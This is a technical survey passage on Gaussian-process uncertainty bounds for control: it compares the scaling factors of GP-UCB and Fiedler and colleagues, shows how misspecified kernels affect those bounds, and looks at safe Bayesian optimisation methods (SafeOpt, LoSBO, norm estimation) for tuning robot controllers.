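Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed GP-UCB, an algorithm that always tries the input where μ(x) + βσ(x) is highest. The analysis needs an interval that holds in every round. For a function with RKHS norm at most B and noise that never exceeds a fixed size, their factor after t measurements is

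β = √(2B² + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ))

Here γₜ is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/σₙ²) over all sets of t inputs. The expression measures how much measurements at those inputs reduce the uncertainty about f. With B = 2, t = 50, δ = 0.1 and γₜ = 10, β is about 850, which is too large for any controller to use. Srinivas and colleagues did not try to make their constants small. In their experiments they used a Bayesian version of the factor, and the algorithm did better after they divided β² by 5.

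Nearly all of the 850 comes from the noise term. By 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a sharper way to handle noise, a self-normalised inequality for linear functions. It measures the accumulated noise relative to a matrix built from the same inputs, so a direction with many measurements can accumulate more noise without loosening the bound in other directions. But the inequality gets looser as the number of features grows, and the squared-exponential kernel has infinitely many features.

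Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, extended the inequality to kernels. One of their algorithms uses the factor

β = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(2/δ)))

where R limits the size of the noise. With the same numbers as before and R = 1, β is 7.3. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) made a similar extension in the same year. For bandit theory the gain was modest: *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) points out that Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the guarantees on total reward only by logarithmic factors. A control engineer cares about the constant, though, and the constant had fallen by a factor of more than 100.

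The remaining term was γₜ. Theory gives its growth rate, which is (log t)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, but not the constant. Srinivas and colleagues describe a way to compute an upper bound. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the most uncertain input, and γₜ is at most 1.58 times the information gain of the inputs it picks. They call the procedure laborious, and the bound still covers the worst possible set of inputs.

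Fiedler and colleagues saw that a controller doesn't need a bound that allows for every set of inputs. Bandit researchers need one because they must guarantee that an algorithm will perform well before it has any data. An engineer who learns a model first and designs the controller afterwards can base the bound on the inputs that were actually measured. Fiedler and colleagues add that bandit researchers already knew of such bounds, for example from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis, but that control engineers did not seem to have tried them with GPs.

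### The 2021 theorem

Suppose f lies in the RKHS of the GP's kernel and has norm at most B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, |μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every input x and every number of measurements N, where

β = B + (R/√λ) √( log det((λ̄/λ)K + λ̄I) + 2 log(1/δ) ), with λ̄ = max{1, λ}

B enters β directly, as it did for measurements without noise.

The real noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that always stays between −R and R meets this condition. The engineer chooses λ, the noise variance in the GP's formulas. The theorem holds for any positive λ, even one that doesn't match the real noise, but Fiedler and colleagues do not know which value is best. If λ = R², the multiplier R/√λ is 1.

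The log-determinant depends on where the measurements lie. For λ up to 1 it simplifies to log det(I + K/λ), which is twice the information gain of the actual inputs. The probability δ enters the bound only through a logarithm under a square root, so requiring more confidence widens the bound only slightly.

The guarantee suits control in two ways. It allows each input to depend on all earlier measurements, as it does when a machine's past determines its next state. It also holds for every N at once, so an engineer may stop collecting data as soon as the interval looks narrow enough.

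The proof splits the error in two. The part of the error that comes from the function values is at most Bσ(x). The part that comes from the noise is at most

(σ(x)/√λ) √(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε)

where ε is the vector of noise values. The matrix in the middle gives a high weight to noise that looks like a smooth function and a low weight to noise that jumps between neighbouring inputs. Chowdhury and Gopalan's inequality limits the whole expression under the root, which produces the log-determinant.

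Their inequality requires a noise variance of at least 1 in the GP. In the first version of the paper, Fiedler and colleagues handled smaller values wrongly, leaving out √λ and the factor λ̄/λ. The correction raised the factors in their main experiment by about two thirds, from 4.20–4.88 to 6.95–8.19.

The theorem also covers a GP that keeps only part of its data, for example the points with the highest posterior variance. It doesn't cover hyperparameters fitted to the same data, because it takes the kernel as given.

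In the earlier example, with one measurement at x = 0 and ℓ = 1, setting B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives a factor β of 5.3. A feasible input existed only for β up to 1.25. The interval at x = 1 extends 4.2 to either side of the mean, which is wider than the interval B gives alone, since a norm of at most 2 already keeps f between −2 and 2. With so little data, the engineer should use the intersection of the two intervals.

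### What the log-determinant rewards

For 50 measurements with B = 2, λ = R² = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a signal variance of 1, the log-determinant is 4.6 and β is 5.0 if all the measurements are at one input. If they are spread at random over an interval ten length-scales wide, the log-determinant is about 20 and β is about 7. If they are so far apart that the function values are uncorrelated, the log-determinant is 55 and β is 9.7. A machine that repeats the same motion produces data closer to the first arrangement, but a bound based on γ would assume the worst arrangement in the machine's whole operating range.

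The reduction is small when the data already cover the range evenly, because evenly spread inputs come close to the maximum information gain. The main advantage in that case is that an engineer can compute the log-determinant exactly from a matrix already required for the GP.

Fiedler and colleagues also prove a bound without a log-determinant, for inputs fixed in advance and independent noise. Its half-width is

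Bσ(x) + R ‖(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)‖ √(N + 2√N √log(1/δ) + 2 log(1/δ))

It is simpler, but it wastes repeated measurements. Take B = 2, R = 0.5, λ = 0.25, δ = 0.01 and a signal variance of 1, with every measurement at one input:

| Measurements at the input | Half-width with the log-determinant | Half-width without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The half-width of the bound without the log-determinant never falls below R. The bound's proof multiplies the length of the weight vector by the length of the noise vector, as if all the noise pushed the prediction the same way, so the bound does not account for noise averaging out.

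More recent work further refines the noise term. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves an inequality that weights each measurement by its own variance, and other new bounds completely separate the noise from the posterior standard deviation.

### Half a million data sets without a violation

A valid bound can still be too cautious, and a simulation with known functions can show by how much. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions on the interval from −1 to 1, each with norm 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 50 random inputs and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. They counted a failure if the function left the uncertainty bounds at any of 1,000 grid points.

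With the correct kernel, none of the 500,000 data sets produced a failure, either for the squared-exponential kernel or for a Matérn kernel, both with length-scale 0.2. The table gives the average β in each setting.

| δ | Squared-exponential, correct | Matérn, correct | Length-scale too short | Length-scale too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.95 | 7.36 | 6.53 | 6.11 |
| 0.01 | 7.39 | 7.78 | 6.97 | 6.64 |
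| 0.001 | 7.80 | 8.16 | 7.39 | 7.11 |
| 0.0001 | 8.19 | 8.53 | 7.77 | 7.54 |

Cutting δ by a factor of 1,000 raises β by only 18 per cent in the squared-exponential case. But at δ = 0.1 the theorem allows 1,000 failures per function, and none occurred, so these intervals were wider than necessary for these functions.

The printed factors are also somewhat larger than the formula gives. The supplement sets both R and λ to 0.5, so R/√λ is 0.71, but the four squared-exponential values match a multiplier of 1. With 0.71, they would range from about 5.5 to 6.4. This does not undermine the result, because the first version of the paper reported no failures with factors below 5.

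To see how much smaller β could be, Fiedler and colleagues repeated the test at δ = 0.01 with 20 values of β, starting at 2. For the Matérn kernel, even β = 2 produced no failures. For the squared-exponential kernel, bounds with β near 2 failed much more than 1 per cent of the time for the worst of the 50 functions. So the popular choice of two standard deviations is not a safe substitute for the theorem's bound, even when the kernel is exactly right.

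The failure rate also depended on how the test functions were generated. One method sums kernel functions centred at random points. The other sums functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, which gives sharper turns for the same norm. Factors near 2 failed more often for these functions. The theorem has to hold for every function with norm at most B, and a random generator may never produce the difficult ones. The absence of failures in half a million data sets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the bound is too cautious.

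### A length-scale that is too short

In practice, nobody knows the true length-scale. Fiedler and colleagues argue that underestimating it is harmless, because functions in the RKHS of a smooth kernel also belong to the RKHS of a rougher one. In their original Proposition 4, they claimed that the theorem then holds without change. They tested this with functions of length-scale 0.5 and a GP with length-scale 0.2, and again found no failures.

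The functions do belong to the larger space, but their norms can grow. On the real line, the squared norm of f is

‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω

where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. Take a single bump k(·, 0) with length-scale 1. Its norm in its own space is 1. In the space of the kernel with length-scale 0.5, the integral gives a squared norm of 1.51, so the norm is 1.23. A bound of B = 1 that was correct for the true kernel is wrong for the GP's kernel, and the proof uses the norm in the GP's kernel.

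Fiedler and colleagues also corrected this point, and now state that the norm can increase between the two spaces and that B must therefore be valid in the misspecified setting. The footnote they added to the proposition refers to the true kernel instead. This looks like a slip, because a bound for the true kernel fails in the example.

B is easy to correct when the ratio of the true length-scale to the GP's is known. With one input, the norm grows by at most the square root of that ratio. The ratio in the test is 2.5, so B should rise from 2 to 3.16, which adds 1.16 to β. With d inputs, the ratio is raised to the power d/2 instead of 1/2. For a robot arm with 21 inputs, halving every length-scale in the GP could require multiplying B by about 1,450.

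The theorem no longer covers an interval with the old B, but this does not prove that the interval would fail. The 50 functions in the test stayed inside the intervals, which were much wider than they needed to be. Fiedler and colleagues also warn that their result is no reason to choose a very short length-scale, because it concerns whether the interval is valid and not how wide it is.

### A length-scale that is too long

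The opposite mistake did cause failures. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with length-scale 0.2 and fitted them with a GP of length-scale 0.5. As the table shows, β fell slightly, because the smoother kernel has a smaller log-determinant. The posterior standard deviation also falls, so the interval narrows even though it needs to be wider.

Out of 50 functions, 2 left the interval more often than δ allows at δ = 0.1, 6 at 0.01, 12 at 0.001 and 13 at 0.0001. All of these came from the orthonormal basis. Sums of kernel bumps, the more common way to generate test functions, produced no failures under the same mismatch, so a researcher who used only those would have missed the problem.

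These counts probably belong to the narrower intervals in the first version by Fiedler and colleagues, where β ran from 3.88 to 4.64. The same counts appear in the corrected paper beside factors about 60 per cent larger, but in its supplement Fiedler and colleagues now report only that some functions failed too often. At δ = 0.0001, a function is counted if it fails in two or more of its 10,000 data sets, and a function that failed at exactly the permitted rate would do so about a quarter of the time. The 2 functions that failed in more than 1,000 of their 10,000 data sets are clearer evidence.

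A larger B would not restore the guarantee. In the integral above, a bump with length-scale 0.2 has an infinite norm for a kernel with length-scale 0.5, because the smooth kernel has too little high-frequency content. On the real line, a bump has a finite norm only if the GP's length-scale is less than 1.41 times the bump's.

### The price of allowing for a wrong kernel

Fiedler and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for a function from the RKHS of a different kernel k̃. The engineer needs the usual norm bound B, now for k̃, and a number ε̃ that limits the difference |k(x, x′) − k̃(x, x′)| for all pairs of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the posterior mean is then at most

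ν(x) = β̄ √(σ²(x) + S²(x)) + C(x) ‖y‖

C(x) = (1/λ + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖)(‖k(x)‖ + √N ε̃) + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ √N ε̃

S²(x) = ε̃ + √N ε̃ ‖(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)‖ + (√N ε̃ + ‖k(x)‖) C(x)

The factor β̄ is β with an extra term, (λ̄/λ)Nε̃, added to the diagonal inside the determinant. S²(x) accounts for the effect of the wrong kernel on the posterior variance, and C(x)‖y‖ accounts for its effect on the posterior mean. The C(x)‖y‖ term also makes the width of the bound depend on the measured values, whereas the ordinary posterior standard deviation does not depend on them.

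In the test with the length-scale that was too long, the new interval contained every function in every data set, but its average width ran from about 72 at δ = 0.1 to 77 at δ = 0.0001. Fiedler and colleagues write that this "indicates some conservatism". The functions have norm 2. The supplement doesn't state the signal variance, but the printed scaling factors fit a value of 1. With that value, every function stays between −2 and 2, so an interval of width 4 would contain them all without using any data. An engineer who didn't know the true kernel could still use the limit |f(x)| ≤ B√(k(x, x) + ε̃). The two squared-exponential kernels differ by at most 0.59, so this limit is 2.52.

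The exact widths are hard to reproduce. They were 95 to 97 in the first version and fell after the correction, even though the correction made β larger. At the stated settings, the term C(x)‖y‖ alone should exceed 100. With any of these figures, the theorem's bound is less informative for a controller than the theorem's assumptions.

One reason is that the proof bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their norms, so the bound does not shrink to zero when the kernels become equal. In the one-observation example with ℓ = 1 and no mismatch, C(1)‖y‖ is (100 + 0.99) × 0.607 × 1, or about 61. More data makes the problem worse, because ‖k(x)‖ and ‖y‖ both grow roughly with the square root of N, so their product grows roughly in proportion to N. Fiedler and colleagues name less conservative robustness results as future work.

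### Average error under a wrong kernel

A Bayesian treatment of mismatch gives much smaller numbers, for a weaker guarantee. Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche (2018), in *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models*, assumed that the function is a sample from a GP with an unknown kernel k, while the engineer predicts with another kernel. The weights h that the engineer's GP gives to the measurements then produce a mean-square error of

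k(x, x) − 2hᵀk(x) + hᵀ(K + σₙ²I)h

where k(x) and K come from the true kernel. If the two kernels agree, this is the ordinary posterior variance.

In the one-observation example, a GP with ℓ = 3 assigns the measurement at x = 0 a weight of 0.937 and gives a standard deviation of 0.34 at x = 1. If the true length-scale is 1, the formula gives a mean-square error of 0.75, so the typical error is 0.87. The standard deviation from the correct GP would be 0.80. The prediction is only slightly worse than the best possible one, so most of the harm comes from the understated standard deviation.

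Because the true kernel is unknown, Beckers and colleagues start with a list of candidate kernels and a range for each hyperparameter. For common kernels, every covariance rises with the length-scale and the signal variance, so its largest and smallest values occur at the ends of the ranges. They bound each term of the formula using whichever of these two values is worse, given the sign of the term's weight. In the example, a length-scale range of 1 to 3 gives a bound of 0.87 on the typical error, which is exact. Widening the range to 0.5 to 3 raises the bound to 1.28. With more measurements the bound becomes loose, because it may combine extreme values that no single kernel produces together.

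In their simulation, the true model was a Matérn GP with length-scale 5.2 and signal standard deviation 1.6. They fitted a squared-exponential GP to ten measurements by maximum likelihood and got a length-scale of 0.36 and a signal standard deviation of 0.32. The fitted GP greatly underestimated its error, while their bound contained the true mean-square error and widened as they extended the ranges. The GP underestimated its error because its signal variance was 25 times too small, even though its length-scale was far too short, which is supposed to be the safe direction. A short length-scale is safe only if the other hyperparameters are right or B is large enough to compensate.

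*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) starts from the same error formula and isolates how much that error exceeds the correct model's error. Neither approach gives a uniform error bound, because a mean-square error is an average at one input.

### The mass-spring-damper controller

Fiedler and colleagues applied their theorem for a correct kernel to a robust MPC method that Soloperto and colleagues had published in 2018. The system is a mass on a spring with a damper and an unknown friction force r:

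x₁⁺ = 0.995x₁ + 0.095x₂ + 0.048u

x₂⁺ = −0.095x₁ + 0.900x₂ + 0.95u − r(x₂)

Here x₁ is the position, x₂ the velocity and u the control input. Both states must stay between −10 and 10, and the input between −3 and 3. The controller has to bring the system to rest near the origin.

The method treats r as a disturbance that may take any value in a given set at each step, and it tightens the constraints so that no sequence of these values can violate them. It therefore doesn't need to assume, as the racing controllers do, that errors at different steps are independent. Before learning, the engineer knows only that r lies between −7 and 7.

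Fiedler and colleagues generated r, with norm 2, from the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.8 and signal variance 4. They measured r at 100 random velocities with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and computed the interval for δ = 0.001. Over a horizon of nine steps, the tightened constraint sets were much larger with the learned interval than with the prior limit of 7.

The original method kept its guarantees without modification. With probability at least 99.9 per cent, the controller respects all limits and drives the system to a neighbourhood of the origin. This probability does not shrink as the controller keeps running, because if the interval contains r at every velocity, every later step is safe.

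The prior limit of 7 makes the comparison look better than it should. A norm of 2 and a signal variance of 4 already imply |r(x)| ≤ 2 × √4 = 4 without any measurements, and an engineer who can assume the norm for the theorem can also use this limit. In a single step from position 0 with full braking, the next velocity stays at or below 10 for every possible r only if 0.9x₂ − 2.85 plus the largest disturbance is at most 10. The current velocity x₂ can therefore be at most 6.5 with a limit of 7, but 9.8 with a limit of 4. Over one step, the norm assumption alone recovers most of the velocity range lost under the limit of 7.

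The data still matter, because disturbances add up over nine steps. Fiedler and colleagues do not report λ or β for this example. If λ equals the true noise variance, the log-determinant would be above 300 and β about 20, by a rough calculation. The posterior standard deviation σ would be about 0.006 where the measurements are dense, and the interval would extend 0.1 to 0.2 on either side of the mean. A large β therefore need not mean a wide interval, because σ falls much faster than β rises when there is little noise and the function is smooth.

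The example favours the theorem in two ways. Soloperto and colleagues had used a Stribeck curve, a standard model of friction that changes sharply near zero velocity. Fiedler and colleagues replaced it with a function built from the GP's own kernel, whose norm they had set themselves. On a real machine, the engineer would have to find B another way, and Fiedler and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. They compared only the constraint sets and did not report how the controller performed when it ran.

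## Tuning a robot's controller without unsafe trials

In the mass-spring-damper example, the engineer had all the data before designing the controller. Tuning a controller on a real robot is riskier, because every data point is a trial run and bad gains can crash the robot. Engineers often use Bayesian optimisation to keep the number of trials small. It fits a GP to the results so far and uses the GP to choose the next trial. The GP's input is now a set of controller parameters, such as two gains, and its output is a score for how well the robot performed with them.

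SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, adds the safety rule that no trial may score below a threshold h. Before each trial, the algorithm checks that the lower end of the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) is at least h, so the robot's safety depends on β.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

The engineer supplies a starting safe set, which contains at least one parameter setting known to be safe. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of parameter change. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the steps of each round:

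1. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every candidate setting x and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call the lower end ℓ(x) and the upper end u(x).
2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. Find the expanders. These are the safe settings x where u(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside the set, so a good result at x could enlarge the set.
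4. Find the maximisers. These are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so any of them could be the optimum.
5. Try the expander or maximiser with the widest interval, and update the GP with the result.

This example reuses the kernel from the earlier one-observation example, with length-scale 1 and noise variance 0.01, and sets h = 0, L = 1 and β = 2. The starting setting, x = 0, scores 1. The interval there runs from 0.79 to 1.19, so every setting within 0.79 of the start joins the safe set. The start is an expander, because a true score of 1.19 would make settings as far away as 1.19 safe. Every setting in the safe set could still be the best, and the interval is widest at the edges of the set, so SafeOpt next tries 0.79 or −0.79.

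At x = 0.79 the GP's interval runs from −0.65 to 2.10, so the trial counts as safe only because of L. Some versions of SafeOpt leave out L and accept a setting only if its own lower bound is above h, which makes them more cautious in this example. The table shows how far the safe set reaches on either side of the start after one measurement. The larger β is the rigorous value calculated earlier for an RKHS norm bound of B = 2.

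| Rule for the safe set | β = 2 | β = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound and L = 1 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Lower bound alone | 0.46 | 0.16 |

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints, each with its own threshold. They proved that, with a valid β, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never trying an unsafe setting, and that after enough trials it comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. It cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

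### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor, with overhead cameras to measure its position. In each trial the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways, and they scored the first five seconds. They tuned two gains of a linear controller, one that sets how hard the quadrotor corrects a position error and one that damps its velocity. The search range deliberately included gains that would certainly have caused a crash. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly, and the safety constraint was that no trial should perform much worse than they did.

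None of the 30 trials broke the constraint, and the best gains gave a fast, smooth response. The first few trials stayed close to the starting point, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the best region.

The researchers used β = 2 in the experiment instead of the value from their own theorem, which they thought might be too conservative for experiments. They also left out L, because a wrong value can make the algorithm unsafe or too cautious. They set the hyperparameters by hand before the first flight and never refitted them, since maximum likelihood is known to give poor results when the algorithm chooses the data.

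Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run. If the GP's probabilities are correct, a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. Thirty such settings with independent errors would include at least one unsafe one about half the time. Most of the real trials were probably not so close to the threshold.

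Another experiment on the same quadrotor ended in a serious crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues were tuning a nonlinear controller and constrained only the average position error. Very aggressive settings keep that error small but amplify measurement noise, which can crash the quadrotor. This could have happened even if the GP's predictions of the position error were accurate throughout, because the constraint did not describe what makes a flight unsafe. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, modeled with its own GP, and the algorithm stopped expanding its safe set before it violated either constraint.

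They also tuned the controller for flying in a circle, with limits on both tracking error and angular velocity. They treated speed as an extra input to the GP, so that results at 1 metre per second helped predict which settings were safe at higher speeds. The quadrotor reached 1.8 metres per second without exceeding either limit.

### How often β = 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a fixed scaling factor, usually 2, 3 or 4. They tested whether fixing the factor matters in practice.

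They first tested the intervals alone. They generated 100 functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and drew 10,000 data sets per function. Each data set had 100 inputs and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The GP used the correct kernel with a length-scale of 0.14. With β = 2, the function left the interval somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

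Much of this failure rate comes from extrapolation. Fiedler and colleagues drew the inputs only from the range 0 to 1 but checked the uncertainty interval on inputs from −2 to 2, so three quarters of the checked range had no data. More than half of that part lies over three length-scales from the nearest possible measurement, where the GP has almost returned to its prior. If the signal variance is 1, the uncertainty interval there covers values from roughly −2 to 2, while a function with norm 10 can reach 10. A function that exceeds 2 in that region falls outside the interval in practically every data set, regardless of the noise.

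The large standard deviation supports this explanation. Counts between 0 and 10,000 with a mean of 2,727 have a standard deviation of at most 4,453, which occurs only if every function fails in all of its data sets or in none. The observed 3,882 is close to that limit, so most functions must have failed in nearly all of their data sets or in hardly any. The average of 27 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how β = 2 performs near the data. The failures near β = 2 in the 2021 test are better evidence, because its data covered the whole range.

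A failure far from the data is also unlikely to cause an unsafe trial, because SafeOpt does not try settings where the lower bound is far below the threshold. So Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average and calculated L from the true function, with a 10 per cent margin. They used δ = 0.01 for the rigorous β. The table's last column gives the score of the setting SafeOpt finally recommends, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

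| Scaling factor | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Rigorous β, norm understated at 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Rigorous β, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Rigorous β, norm overstated at 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

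The paper's text describes one function, on which SafeOpt made unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2, in 1,338 with the norm understated at 2.5, and in none with the true norm. The table shows that these counts are the worst among the 100 functions. For β = 2, the average is about a seventh of the worst case, but the worst case still matters for a frequentist guarantee. With the understated norm, the average failure rate of 0.86 per cent is within the permitted 1 per cent, while the rate on the worst function is 13 times the permitted rate.

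These results also suggest that the quadrotor experiment is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough. With β = 2, about 96 per cent of the simulated runs had no unsafe trial, so an engineer should expect a single run on a real quadrotor to have none even if the intervals are too narrow.

A wrong length-scale can cause failures even when the norm is right. Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a length-scale four times too long and used the rigorous β with the true norm. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, since the worst function's failure rate cannot be below the average, but both are far above 1 per cent.

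### Why nobody can put a number on the norm

The rigorous β prevented every unsafe trial when it was calculated from the true norm, which Fiedler and colleagues knew because they had built the functions themselves. They argue that no existing method turns engineering knowledge about a real robot into a numerical bound on the norm.

The norm can be written in several known ways. Some formulas build it up from the function's values at finitely many points, but they need exact values of an unknown function, and numerically they generally give only lower bounds, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. For many common kernels, the norm can be written as a weighted sum of squared coefficients or as the Fourier integral from the previous section, which gives a large weight to high frequencies. Both help theorists understand what a large norm means, but an engineer who knows roughly how much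 a gain affects the overshoot cannot calculate either from that knowledge.

A function's norm has little to do with what an engineer can see. For example, under a squared-exponential kernel with signal variance 1 and length-scale ℓ, the ripple 0.01 exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)) cos(4x/ℓ) has a squared norm of 0.01² cosh(16). Its norm is therefore 21, twice that of the test functions above. Yet adding the ripple to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 and its slope by at most 0.04 per length-scale, and the ripple fades out within a few length-scales. To bound the norm, the engineer would have to rule out ripples that are too small to notice in noisy trials.

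Guessing a very large norm is safe but can stop the search. In the one-observation example, the lower bound at the starting point falls below the threshold once B exceeds 6.7. No neighbouring setting then qualifies, and SafeOpt can only repeat the starting trial until the noise averages out. In the simulations, 30 per cent of runs failed to get started with the true norm, and 68 per cent failed with twice that value. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a guess of five times the true norm leaves SafeOpt with no setting it can try.

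The engineer cannot find a good norm bound by trial and error either, because the algorithm is meant to prevent unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on a norm bound.

Researchers still assume a known norm bound. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) plans paths for robots that may skid or push unknown objects, and uses a GP to learn which states are safe. It assumes a known bound on the norm of the safety function and uses it as a Lipschitz constant, with distance measured through the kernel. This is mathematically sound, since a function with norm B cannot change by more than B times that distance. But if the assumed bound is too small, the robot may treat states as safe even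 though they are too far from those it has measured.

### Taking safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which does not use the GP for safety. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds. After a trial at xₜ with measured score yₜ, it adds every setting x to the safe set for which

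yₜ − E − L|xₜ − x| ≥ h

The rest of SafeOpt stays the same. The GP still picks the most useful trial, but only from this set.

The true score at xₜ is at least yₜ − E, because the noise is at most E. The score at x can be lower than the score at xₜ by at most L|xₜ − x|. So f(x) ≥ yₜ − E − L|xₜ − x| ≥ h, and x is safe. Since the starting set and every addition to it are safe, every trial is certain to be safe if L and E are correct, whatever the kernel, hyperparameters and β.

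In the one-observation example, with L = 1 and noise that never exceeds 0.3, the safe set reaches 0.70 on either side of the start, compared with 0.46 for SafeOpt with the rigorous β.

On the 100 test functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to get started in only 0.02 per cent of runs, and had a final performance of 90.9 per cent, better than any version of SafeOpt in the table. It used β = 2 to choose its trials. A β that is too small is harmless here and can even help, because the algorithm uses fewer trials to reduce uncertainty.

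LoSBO gives up several things in return:

- **Gaussian noise.** No finite E limits Gaussian noise, so the engineer has to argue that the real noise has a hard limit.
- **Averaging.** The safety rule uses one measurement at a time, so it does not combine repeated trials to reduce the noise. Fiedler and colleagues even set E to twice the noise limit in their experiments. Otherwise a setting just above the threshold could give a measurement below it and look like a safety violation.
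- **A guarantee of finding the optimum.** The proof for SafeOpt relies on the GP to enlarge the safe set, so it does not carry over. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, though they did not come across any.

The engineer also has to know L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. In the earlier *PACSBO* paper, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) argue that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is itself delicate. Estimating L from trials on the robot is circular, because those trials already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions in their LoSBO experiments, so the experiments do not resolve this problem. They tested wrong kernels and length-scales, but not a value of L that was too small.

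One advantage of L over the norm is that other engineers can check and dispute it, because it is a rate of change in units they know, such as centimetres of tracking error per unit of gain. With a length-scale of 1, the ripple in the earlier example would add at most 0.04 to L.

A single L can still make the search very slow, because controllers often behave very differently near the limit of stability. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of the system xₖ₊₁ = axₖ, which is stable for a = 0.9999 and diverges for a = 1.0001. Suppose the system starts at 1, a trial lasts 350 steps, like the quadrotor's, and the final state must not exceed 1. The final state is a³⁵⁰, whose slope is almost zero at a = 0.9 and 350 at a = 1. L must be at least 350, the steepest slope, so each trial can extend the safe range by at most 1/350. Getting from a = 0.9 to 0.99 takes at least 32 trials, more than the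 whole quadrotor experiment used, even though the final state hardly changes over most of that range.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues rely on the norm, as SafeOpt does, but estimate it from the trials. *PACSBO* does this by generating random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise and comparing their norms. The 2025 paper does the same with a stronger guarantee. The norm of the GP's posterior mean is not a safe estimate, because it tends to approach the true norm from below as data come in.

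In the 2025 version, each random function is a sum of about 500 kernel functions, with random centres and coefficients between −1 and 1, except for the coefficients that the measurements determine. The algorithm generates 1,000 such functions and sorts them by norm. If the true norm were one more draw from the same distribution, it would have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding all the others, so the largest random norm would almost certainly be an upper bound. But a few extreme norms could make that bound far too cautious, so the algorithm discards the largest ones, just under 80 at the paper's settings, and takes the next. It also uses a neural network's prediction of the norm as a lower limit on the estimate.

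With 99 per cent confidence over the random sample, the estimate then has a 90 per cent probability of being at least as large as the true norm. Combined with δ = 0.01 for the noise, the guaranteed probability of a run without unsafe trials is only about 89 per cent (0.9 × 0.99), compared with the 99 per cent that Fiedler and colleagues aimed for with SafeOpt.

The 90 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from one distribution. Nobody can sample from the process that produced the real score function, and Tokmak and colleagues concede that they impose a prior on it and are essentially in the Bayesian setting. The figure is therefore an average over functions like the random ones.

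The bound also depends on the distribution the designer chooses for the random functions' coefficients. If the coefficients are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the average squared norm of a sum of N kernel functions with signal variance 1 is N/3. With the 100 functions used in *PACSBO*, this gives a norm of about 5.8 before any measurements. The true norm in that paper's example was 1. Tokmak and colleagues report that the method required a bound of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the 5.71 reflects the designer's settings much more than the data. A function with norm 20 that looked smooth at the first five trials could get a similar bound, and drawing more random functions would not correct it.

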